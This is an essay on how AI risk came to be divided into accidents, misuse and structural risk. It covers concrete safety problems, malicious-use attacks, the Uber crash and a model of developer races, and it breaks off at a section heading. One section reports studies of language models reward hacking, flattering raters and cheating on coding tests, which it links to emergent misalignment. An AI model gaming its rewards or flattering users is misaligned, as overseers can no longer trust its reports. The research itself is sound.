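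**Distributional shift.** The robot learns on a factory floor and then works in an office, where the factory's cleaning chemicals are too harsh. One remedy is to reweight the training examples. If tiled floors made up 10% of what the robot saw in the factory but make up 50% of what it sees in the office, the designer counts each tiled-floor example five times. In general, an example *x* gets the weight *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*, its frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one. This gives a good estimate of how the robot will perform if the right response to each input stays the same, which the designer can't check without labelled examples from the office. Reweighting also fails for anything absent from the training data. If the factory had no pets, the formula divides by zero, and the robot may try to wash an office cat with soap. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted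 systems that detect when they can't respond reliably, and proposed a speech recogniser that flags its own uncertainty as a first test.

### The report on attacks

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) cited the earlier paper as an example of AI safety research, which they took to be about unintended harm, and said they would cover intentional harm. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation used AI, or tampered with someone else's AI, to undermine another party's security. The technology had to exist already or be plausible within five years. They judged whether an outcome was harmful "from the victim's point of view", so their definition presumably covers a police state whose officials believe they are keeping order.

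The report divides attacks into three domains. In digital security, the main concern was the labour that attacks require. A criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, or research one person and write a convincing message, which works better but takes time. AI could make the convincing message nearly as quick to produce as the crude one. The group also expected voice imitation, automated hacking, and the poisoning of data from which other AI systems learn. In physical security, they described attackers who turn consumer drones into weapons, make self-driving cars crash, or release thousands of tiny drones, too many for human pilots to steer individually. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. They thought these were most serious under authoritarian governments but could also damage public debate in democracies. They expected protecting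 people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hackers.

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should consider possible misuse when they choose what to study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use problems. An example is red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses.
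- More kinds of people should take part, including security specialists, ethicists, businesses and the public.

The first two responded to a problem raised by participants at the workshop behind the report. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers may avoid the subject because they fear that talk of malicious use will damage the field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring regulation too early. Karnofsky had cited much the same fear of early regulation as a reason for caution about funding work on misuse.

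The most contentious proposals were about publication. Machine learning researchers usually shared their results freely, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment first. They also suggested that a company might let customers use a model without giving them its technical details. Leading AI companies now sell most of their models this way, though they have commercial reasons to do so.

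### What neither document covered

Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect threats, such as those mass unemployment might create. They also excluded threats from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors", such as competing developers who cut corners on safety, or conflicts that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and said they needed further study.

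| Harm | Amodei and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A badly designed system harms people | Covered | Left to AI safety research |
| A criminal uses AI to attack someone | Set aside as "abuse" | Covered |
| A criminal fools or corrupts someone else's AI | Set aside as "security" | Covered |
| An algorithm discriminates | Set aside as "fairness" | Set aside as unintentional |
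| AI causes mass unemployment | Set aside as economics | Excluded as indirect |
| Competing developers neglect safety | Not discussed | Excluded as system-level |
| Fast autonomous weapons escalate a conflict | Not discussed | Excluded as system-level |

Neither agenda covers the last four rows. Other researchers were at least working on discrimination and unemployment, and both groups referred to those researchers. The last two rows are close to the nuclear deterrence problem that Amodei raised with Open Philanthropy in 2015 and that disappeared from its list in 2016.

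The 2018 group said it left these dangers out because they were beyond its scope. It didn't argue that they were improbable or impossible to study. It also had suitable people. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written a model of competing AI developers, attended the workshop, and Paul Scharre, who had written about the operational risks of autonomous weapons, co-wrote the report. But the organisers had called the workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", and neither danger needs a bad actor. This is some of the better evidence that the category itself determined what went into a document. It doesn't show that anyone gave up research on the excluded dangers, and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the report, returned to them with Zwetsloot the following year.

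Fairness was also less clearly a separate topic than the table suggests. In both interviews, Amodei's example of distributional shift was a Google photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. He explained that the program had been trained mostly on photos of white people and had given no warning that it was processing something unfamiliar. A discrimination researcher could have used the same example, but would probably have asked why nobody had collected better training photos.

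### Authors, venues and uptake

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, who wrote for researchers like themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came from a much more mixed group, drawn from 14 institutions according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). The group included employees of the security company Endgame, a scholar from Yale's Information Society Project, a digital-rights campaigner from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a weapons analyst from the Center for a New American Security. The project began with two days of discussion in Oxford in February 2017, and on the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practicable.

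The 2016 agenda spread quickly among machine learning researchers. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a "milestone". Amodei told Conn that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised it. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it as a guide to what Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

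Amodei soon moved to OpenAI, where by July 2017 he and Paul Christiano were the whole safety team, with a third person about to join. By then they had published a follow-up paper with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. As Amodei explained to Wiblin, a program shows a person two short clips of its own behaviour, and the person picks the better one. The program uses many such choices to build a model of what the person wants, then tries to score highly on that model, occasionally showing the person more clips. This addresses reward hacking, because nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour, and scalable oversight, because the person judges only a small sample. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI still thought it was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see how it related to more advanced AI.

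Technical safety researchers still meet around machine learning conferences. According to *AI in 2025*, more than 300 people attended an alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025, just before NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* presented the 2018 report as a call to a different audience, governments and corporations. The report's influence is harder to trace, because policy recommendations don't produce a series of experiments to follow. Some governments now do the kind of work it called for. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether AI systems could help criminals, with advice from national security officials and experts on serious crime. But a government with a growing fraud problem might well have started this testing without the report.

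### Raji and Dobbe's test against real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper whose newest references date from 2020, compared three of the five problems with real failures. It found that the 2016 vocabulary described part of each failure but missed much of the cause.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes in which people didn't use an existing safety mechanism. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, and the human operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could review how their operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken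 over but didn't, and investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the main causes.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using its customers' records, which led to a lawsuit over privacy. They argued that companies sometimes know their systems will hurt other people and go ahead because they themselves benefit. Such a harm is hard to place in the two-way split. The company doesn't want it, so it isn't misuse in the usual sense, but it isn't much of an accident either if somebody foresaw and accepted it. Raji and Dobbe also added harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as low pay for the workers who label its training data.

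They illustrated scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, in which a Houston cancer centre had invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records from the system, so developers trained it on treatment guidelines and journal articles instead. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, the evidence for approval included only four lung cancer patients, too few to alter Watson's advice. This case fits the 2016 account best, since the developers relied on an easily obtained substitute for what they cared about.

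The cases show that the categories leave out important causes, but not how often this matters, because Raji and Dobbe looked for one example to fit each problem. Their example for safe exploration is also debatable, since a car that mistakes a lorry for the sky looks more like a case of distributional shift. Better software would have saved both lives whatever the managers and drivers did, so there was a technical problem worth solving.

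The best reply to critics of the narrow scope is that it made the problems workable. Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI had doubted whether anyone could usefully work on safety yet, and that he wanted to show them something concrete. He never said the list of problems was complete. A machine learning researcher can test a new reward function in a few weeks, but can't run an experiment on Uber's management. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published a year after the list, suggests that the approach worked.

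This reply explains why the paper left out safety culture, but not why it left out security. Researchers were already running experiments on inputs that fool image classifiers, and Amodei and colleagues discussed such inputs as something an agent might exploit to get undeserved reward. They treated a criminal's use of the same weakness as a separate topic. Security had its own researchers by 2016, but safe exploration also had a large literature, and they included it even though they called it arguably the most studied of the five problems. Since neither tractability nor neglect accounts for the difference, the definition of an accident probably does.

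The reply also doesn't justify using "AI safety" to refer only to accidents. That usage was still current in September 2026, when *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* introduced the five accident problems as the "classic statement" of the modern AI safety problem.

### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is the most visibly active of the five, and it has kept its name. The 2016 paper warned that an agent could exploit errors in a learned reward function. Learning from human preferences later became a standard way to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it proved open to reward hacking too. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, the model learns to flatter. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites this tendency in recent OpenAI chat models as evidence that the problem persists despite many proposed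 remedies.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* adapted a set of small simulated worlds that Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had helped build in 2017. An agent moves about a grid and collects a visible reward, while the experimenters also score it on a hidden safety objective. Leading language models, without any training on the task, earned high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Further training did not reliably help, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and stuck to it without discovering the safe one. The 2016 worry about exploration was that agents would try dangerous things, whereas these models explored too little.

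*Countdown-Code* (2026) extends the study of reward hacking to a newer training method, with a testbed for models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys the field and connects reward hacking with "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. If that connection holds up, a model that learns to cheat on coding tests may become less trustworthy in general, which would make reward hacking a more serious problem than it appeared in the example of the robot with closed eyes.

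Scalable oversight has also kept its name. Bowman and colleagues extended the term to language models in a 2022 paper, and it now usually means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Distributional shift is now mostly called "robustness" or "out-of-distribution generalisation", and part of it falls under the "unintentional misalignment" that Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study in 2025.

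The other two problems, safe exploration and side effects, are harder to follow under their old names. Safe exploration still matters for robots, which can break things while they learn, but a language model that tries a bad sentence in training usually does no damage. That changes once the model can run programs or send messages. Side effects had their own test among the 2017 grid worlds, but a model that earns its visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective is now called a reward hacker. That description also fits the robot that broke the vase.

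## The 2019 proposal to add structural risk, and the dispute over it

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" on AI risk in an article for Lawfare, a website about national security law. This gave a name to the dangers that the report on attacks had excluded a year earlier. Dafoe had co-written that report, and he and Zwetsloot thanked its lead author, Miles Brundage, for his input on the article. They thought analysts had described misuse and accidents well, but that policies based on those two ideas alone would address too few problems with too few remedies.

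### The last step before a harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain of causes behind a harm is often long, and that governments have more chances to intervene than the categories of misuse and accidents suggest. People who think in those categories tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. The remedies they think of also apply to that step, such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment of culprits to deter others.

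Their historical example was the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war. Historians still dispute how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

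Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated their test of whether one agent's behaviour makes a difference with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In an invented example, 100 skiers cross a slope, each with an independent 2% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 86.7%. If one skier stays at home, the chance falls to 86.5%. If somebody stabilises the slope so that each skier has only a 1% chance, it falls to 63.4%.

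The answer changes if there are only two skiers. The chance of an avalanche is then about 4%, and keeping one skier at home halves it. The test therefore works best when many people are involved, so it fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example poorly.

### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

Their example was nuclear deterrence, the problem Amodei had raised with Open Philanthropy in 2015. A nuclear-armed country deters attack by being able to strike back after a surprise attack, so it hides its missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers, or protects them in other ways. AI might help a rival collect and process enough data to track these weapons and destroy them first. A country that feared this would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

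Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that the resulting war might not involve AI, even though AI had made it more likely by changing the leaders' situation. They thought it was not yet clear how plausible this was, but they expected similar effects elsewhere. If AI helps hackers more than defenders, for example, countries will have more reason to break into one another's networks in advance. AI could also favour large companies and create monopolies, or make it cheaper to collect and sell personal data.

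The deterrence scenario clearly involves neither misuse nor an accident, but it may not pass the one-agent test. A nuclear stand-off may have only two sides, so if the country building the tracking system gave it up and its rival believed this, much of the added danger would disappear. The danger is therefore structural if an "agent" is an engineer or a general, but perhaps not if it is a state. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that a state is unlikely to give up such an advantage alone, since no higher authority can hold other states to the same rule. But the test concerns only what would happen if one agent behaved differently, not how likely it is to do so.

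### Competitive pressure and the Uber crash

Existing institutions and markets can also affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the Uber crash in Tempe, which Raji and Dobbe also discussed. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

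Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, described the same pressure, citing employees and internal documents. The chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to ride in one of the cars around April 2018, a month after the crash. The unit turned off the emergency braking partly to impress him.

The official investigation complicates this account, because it shows that the commentators who blamed the vision system were at least partly right. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) came out nine months after the Lawfare article. The car's radar first detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded the record of her movements whenever the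 classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for a second, as Uber had designed it to.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that they had considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

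These technical reasons don't rule out the pressure employees described. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving, so engineers could evidently solve the compatibility problem once they had enough reason to.

The operator poses the larger difficulty for Zwetsloot and Dafoe. She was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. One person's different behaviour would probably have saved a life, so by the one-agent test this was an ordinary accident. But the investigators also called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Another operator might have done the same on another night, so the risk of similar crashes across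 Uber's fleet does not count as an ordinary accident under the test.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Transport Topics (2019) reported that he called the failings of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem". The NTSB made six recommendations, all to institutions: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

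Accident investigators were already tracing the longer chain of causes without a third category of risk, so the word "accident" doesn't have to restrict attention to the last step. It did so in AI partly because the people who used it were looking for problems that machine learning researchers could solve.

### Who would study it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the ethicists, engineers and dual-use experts already working on AI risk. Many social scientists and historians spend their careers studying how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. Apart from some economists, few of them had paid much attention to AI, and they would need technical experts to explain what the systems could do.

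The remedies would also differ. Laws and courts can change the incentives of every company in a country at once, if regulators have the money and skill, but it is harder to change incentives between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons posed serious accident risks, but thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries were "operating at machine speed". A treaty would need a common definition of the problem, agreed limits, ways to monitor them and credible punishments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer.

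Their argument implies that the two-way split influenced which experts people consulted and which policies they considered. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern they saw, but they gave no example of a funder or organiser turning down work on structure because it fitted neither category.

### From a perspective to a category

In a 2020 account of what AI governance should cover, Dafoe suggested another explanation for the focus on misuse and accidents, which he connected to people's expectations about advanced AI. Someone who expects a single superintelligent machine to emerge soon has good reason to concentrate on the few groups that might build it, and on the last chance to correct it before they switch it on. Dafoe thought that scenario was worth preparing for, but described two others. Many AI systems might interact in something more like an ecology, or AI might be a general-purpose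 technology like electricity or the combustion engine. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one person.

If Dafoe was right, a belief about superintelligence may have both directed the early research and made the two categories seem sufficient. This explanation fits the history from Bostrom to *Superintelligence* at least as well as the idea that the categories came first.

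Dafoe also argued that structural causes can matter for existential risk even when they don't lead directly to extinction. He compared them to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. He counted competition as one such cause because it can push developers to sacrifice safety or anything else they value. One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby equipment. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a developer win. Formal models of racing cover this trade-off between safety and winning in more detail.

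By 2022 some writers were treating structure as a third category of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed all three, citing the 2018 report for misuse and the Lawfare article for structure. The Lawfare article's subtitle, "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", may have encouraged this, although its text described structure as a perspective that should complement the other two.

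Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, tried to restore the original meaning. They noticed that people were using "structural risk" for several different ideas, and that they themselves had been confused about where the category ended. They recommended treating structure primarily as a way of examining any risk, by asking what incentives lead even competent and well-meaning people to cause harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, and it is better to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

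They still found it useful to distinguish AI risks with structural causes from non-AI risks that AI makes worse. Both groups overlap with misuse, and the first also overlaps with accidents.

| Example from Clarke and Whittlestone | Structural cause | Also misuse or an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's engineers disable a brake | Pressure to match competitors | Accident |
| Researchers publish language models, and others use them for mass misinformation | Reputation and publication requirements | Misuse |
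| Companies and armies gradually hand control to AI | Economic and military competition | Neither |
| AI speeds up biotechnology, and malicious people use the results | Greater rewards for risky research | Misuse |
| States use AI to find rivals' nuclear weapons | Fear of losing the ability to strike back | Neither |
| AI helps large companies grow larger | Greater returns to scale | Neither |

Clarke later doubted that even this much classification was worthwhile. David Krueger had commented under the post that nobody should call the Uber crash simply an accident. He found it hard to believe that the engineers hadn't realised they were making the cars less safe. Clarke agreed, and wrote that the main point was that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Clarke thought that labelling each case by the cause that mostly produced it added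 "unnecessary/confusing abstraction", and that it was unclear what "mostly" meant.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

In January 2023 Krueger took his complaint to a wider audience in his post attacking the division. He wrote that most existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people would bear much of the harm, as happens with other unregulated technologies. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He thought "misuse" made this sound like the work of a supervillain and was no more accurate than "accident".

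Krueger didn't explain how he arrived at "most". He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they had advised against estimating the structural share of the risk. A more defensible version of his claim is that bad incentives contribute to most of the scenarios people worry about. He observed that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom involve races between developers and teams that find excuses to cut corners.

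Krueger preferred a scale that lawyers use for responsibility. It runs from intent, through known side effects, a known chance of harm (recklessness), and a chance of harm the person should have known about (negligence), to a true accident, which nobody could have expected them to foresee. The two-way split covers the ends of this scale but not the middle. If Krueger was right about what Uber's engineers knew, for example, disabling the brake was reckless and so falls in the middle.

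Several people who replied to Krueger thought "accident" already covered the middle. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associated the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which he said was how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah made a similar point about Boeing and added that "structural" seemed to him to excuse people more than "accident" does, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that discourage care.

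This part of the dispute is mostly about connotations, and each side has evidence from ordinary speech. But Shah identified a real problem with the structural vocabulary. If competition explains why a company released an unsafe system, its managers can cite it as an excuse. Krueger wanted to hold developers responsible and also to blame the structure. These positions are compatible, but people who hear only that the structure is to blame may forget that developers are responsible too.

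Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the distinction on practical grounds. He needed some term for an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on, as opposed to one that kills everyone because those people wanted it to. Newcomers tended to assume he was talking about the second, he wrote, "even after the first 25 times" he told them he wasn't. Krueger accepted that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used the split to make this point, and that it was probably a useful simplification there.

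Bensinger defined the split by what the developers intended, and Krueger asked whether he meant an outcome they had sought or merely one they had known about. The difference matters when a company foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway, which Krueger considered normal. Bensinger was wary of using "recklessness" instead, because a researcher who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else, and the discussion would shift from the properties of the AI to the developer's psychology.

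Under Bensinger's rule, a would-be dictator whose AI escapes control has caused an accident. This rule also focuses on the AI, the last step before the harm, which is the kind of focus that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised. Keeping the AI away from someone with those ambitions, a measure against misuse, could have prevented the disaster. The rule identifies the cases that concern alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that the dictator's intentions played no part in causing the disaster.

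Byrnes himself gave a counterexample to the split. He imagined a war in which generals on both sides tell their AI systems to win, and the systems kill everyone in the crossfire. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems do what their users asked, or misuse, because neither side is necessarily a bad actor. He agreed with Krueger that "accident vs misuse" was not a good dichotomy for existential risk. But he still thought the line between what designers want from an AI and what they don't was fairly solid, and that he could usually set aside exceptions like the war. Krueger thought the line was less solid, since it would be odd to say that the designers had intended human extinction.

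David Johnston, another commenter, argued that solving alignment would address accidents but not structural risk. Reducing structural risk would require working out which actions are dangerous and stopping anyone from taking them, and new ways to get AI to do impressive things would matter less, even if they were safe. If he was right, someone who accepted Krueger's estimate of the risk would have reason to move money from technical research to regulation and international agreements.

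### Kilian's attempt at a research method

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to turn the structural perspective into something researchers could measure and simulate. The paper, which Kilian revised in May 2025, builds on Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups and adds a third:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Existing norms or incentives come first. Software developers traditionally share their work, for example, so a company may publish a powerful model whose safeguards a malicious user can then remove.
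- **Antecedent AI system causes.** A new AI capability comes first and changes society. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that feed political polarisation, and surveillance that makes nuclear weapons easier to find.
- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each change reinforces another. Companies cut corners to stay ahead, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the extra money intensifies the race.

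Kilian admitted that sorting risks this way was "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each change sets off others. The paper traces all three to trust, power and incentives, which can operate at any level from individuals to the whole world. For instance, a government that distrusts its rival may put untested AI into its defences, giving the rival a reason to do the same.

The first proposed tool is an index of structural risk, like those that governments and companies use to judge a country's political stability. It would measure how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it, whether governments and companies are improving or neglecting their policies, and how much people and organisations depend on AI. Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine the results into a score for a country or the world.

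The second tool is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many actors that follow set rules. A researcher could represent companies, states and criminals, assign each a level of trust, power and incentive, and run the model thousands of times with different policies. The results might show, for example, whether a safety rule slows a race or just moves it elsewhere. Officials could then test their plans in war games based on scenarios from the model.

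Kilian proposed these methods but scored no countries and reported no simulation results, so the paper provides no evidence that the index would predict anything. The index would also measure pressures rather than harms. A country might get a worse score simply because its businesses use a lot of AI, and someone would have to decide how much good policy makes up for how much military use. Publishing powerful models counts as a danger, but Kilian also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that restricting them would concentrate power in a few hands. That would be a structural risk too, so anyone producing a single score would have to decide which is worse.

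### A category of harms or a way to explain them

Kilian calls structural risk a "distinct category" but later says it may be clearer as a perspective. The second description is better supported, because incentives help explain both the Uber crash, which can also count as an accident, and the spread of misinformation, which can also count as misuse. The one-agent test doesn't reliably separate a third group either, because the result depends on whether the agent is a person or a state, and on whether the test is applied to one event or a whole class of events.

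A narrower category, limited to harms in which nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions, is coherent. It includes the nuclear deterrence scenario, Byrnes's war and the gradual handover of control under competitive pressure. Open Philanthropy's lists and the agendas of 2016 and 2018 left these dangers out, so researchers need a name for them.

Whether people treat structural risk as a category or a perspective affects what they leave out of their plans. An organisation can exclude a category in one sentence, as Google DeepMind later did after defining structural risks. If structure is a perspective, it still has to ask what incentives might lead its own staff to release an unsafe model, because that question is part of preventing accidents.

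## Competition between AI developers

Competition was behind several of the cases that people wanted to call structural, including the disabled brake in Uber's car. Researchers had a mathematical model of competing AI developers by 2013, two years before Open Philanthropy wrote its first list of AI risks. But competition had no heading of its own in that list or in the agendas of 2016 and 2018.

### A model of the race

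*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

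A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters. If *µ* is 2, the best possible team can lead the worst by 2 points, while a team that abandons every precaution gains only 1 point.

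Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, in three situations that differ in what the teams know about one another. The simplest example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 1% risk of disaster, which roughly cancels the gain. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the chance of disaster is zero.

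If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to take risks, because it will seldom win by being careful. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8 and a team with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team still wins, by 0.8 to 0.6, but its AI now has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance is 33%.

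If every team's capability is public, the stronger team can see that its rival is only 0.4 behind. At an enmity of 1, the rival would accept any risk to avoid losing, so it could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%. Information sometimes helps, because a leader who is at least 1 point ahead knows it can take full precautions without losing. But three races in four are closer than that, and the average chance of disaster is 42%.

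The more capable team wins in all three situations, so skipping precautions doesn't change who finishes first. It only reduces each team's chance of building an AI that works, from 50% to 33% when teams know their own capabilities and to 29% when they know everyone's. Both teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful and trust each other to do so.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

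| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams can be more dangerous when they know only their own capabilities than when everything is public. If *µ* and enmity are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster in the first case and 67% in the second. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

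Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. They also suggested favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time. Their advice on secrecy was less settled. Keeping capabilities secret may make a hostile race safer, but they noted in a footnote that it also makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

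### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the first AI built determines the outcome. A team that finishes second gains nothing from its AI, and that AI can't cause a disaster later. The model leaves out small disasters along the way that might frighten teams into slowing down, as well as regulators and customers who could punish a careless team. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas Krueger and Shah argued about negligence largely in terms of developers who don't know the risk but should.

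The most disputable assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has built much of the company's strategy on the opposite idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that uses competition to spread good practices. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

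Amodei admitted that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His recruits are evidence only about practices that outsiders can see and like. The model concerns the other precautions, which take time and attract no staff or customers. Dafoe had made the same distinction in reply to a reader.

The model's numbers can't be used to make predictions, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or say what *µ* is for language models. The model is useful because it shows that teams with ordinary motives can cause a disaster that none of them wants, even when they all understand the danger. The disaster could be the kind of accident that Yudkowsky or Amodei had described, which may be why people who already had a category for accidents didn't see a need for another category.

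At least one developer, OpenAI, took the problem seriously early on. In its 2018 charter, it worried that the last stage of building human-level AI might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model's terms, helping the other project would merge two teams and bring the enmity between them close to zero. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the other project was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success, and it said it would settle the details case by case.

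### Critch and Krueger's research agenda

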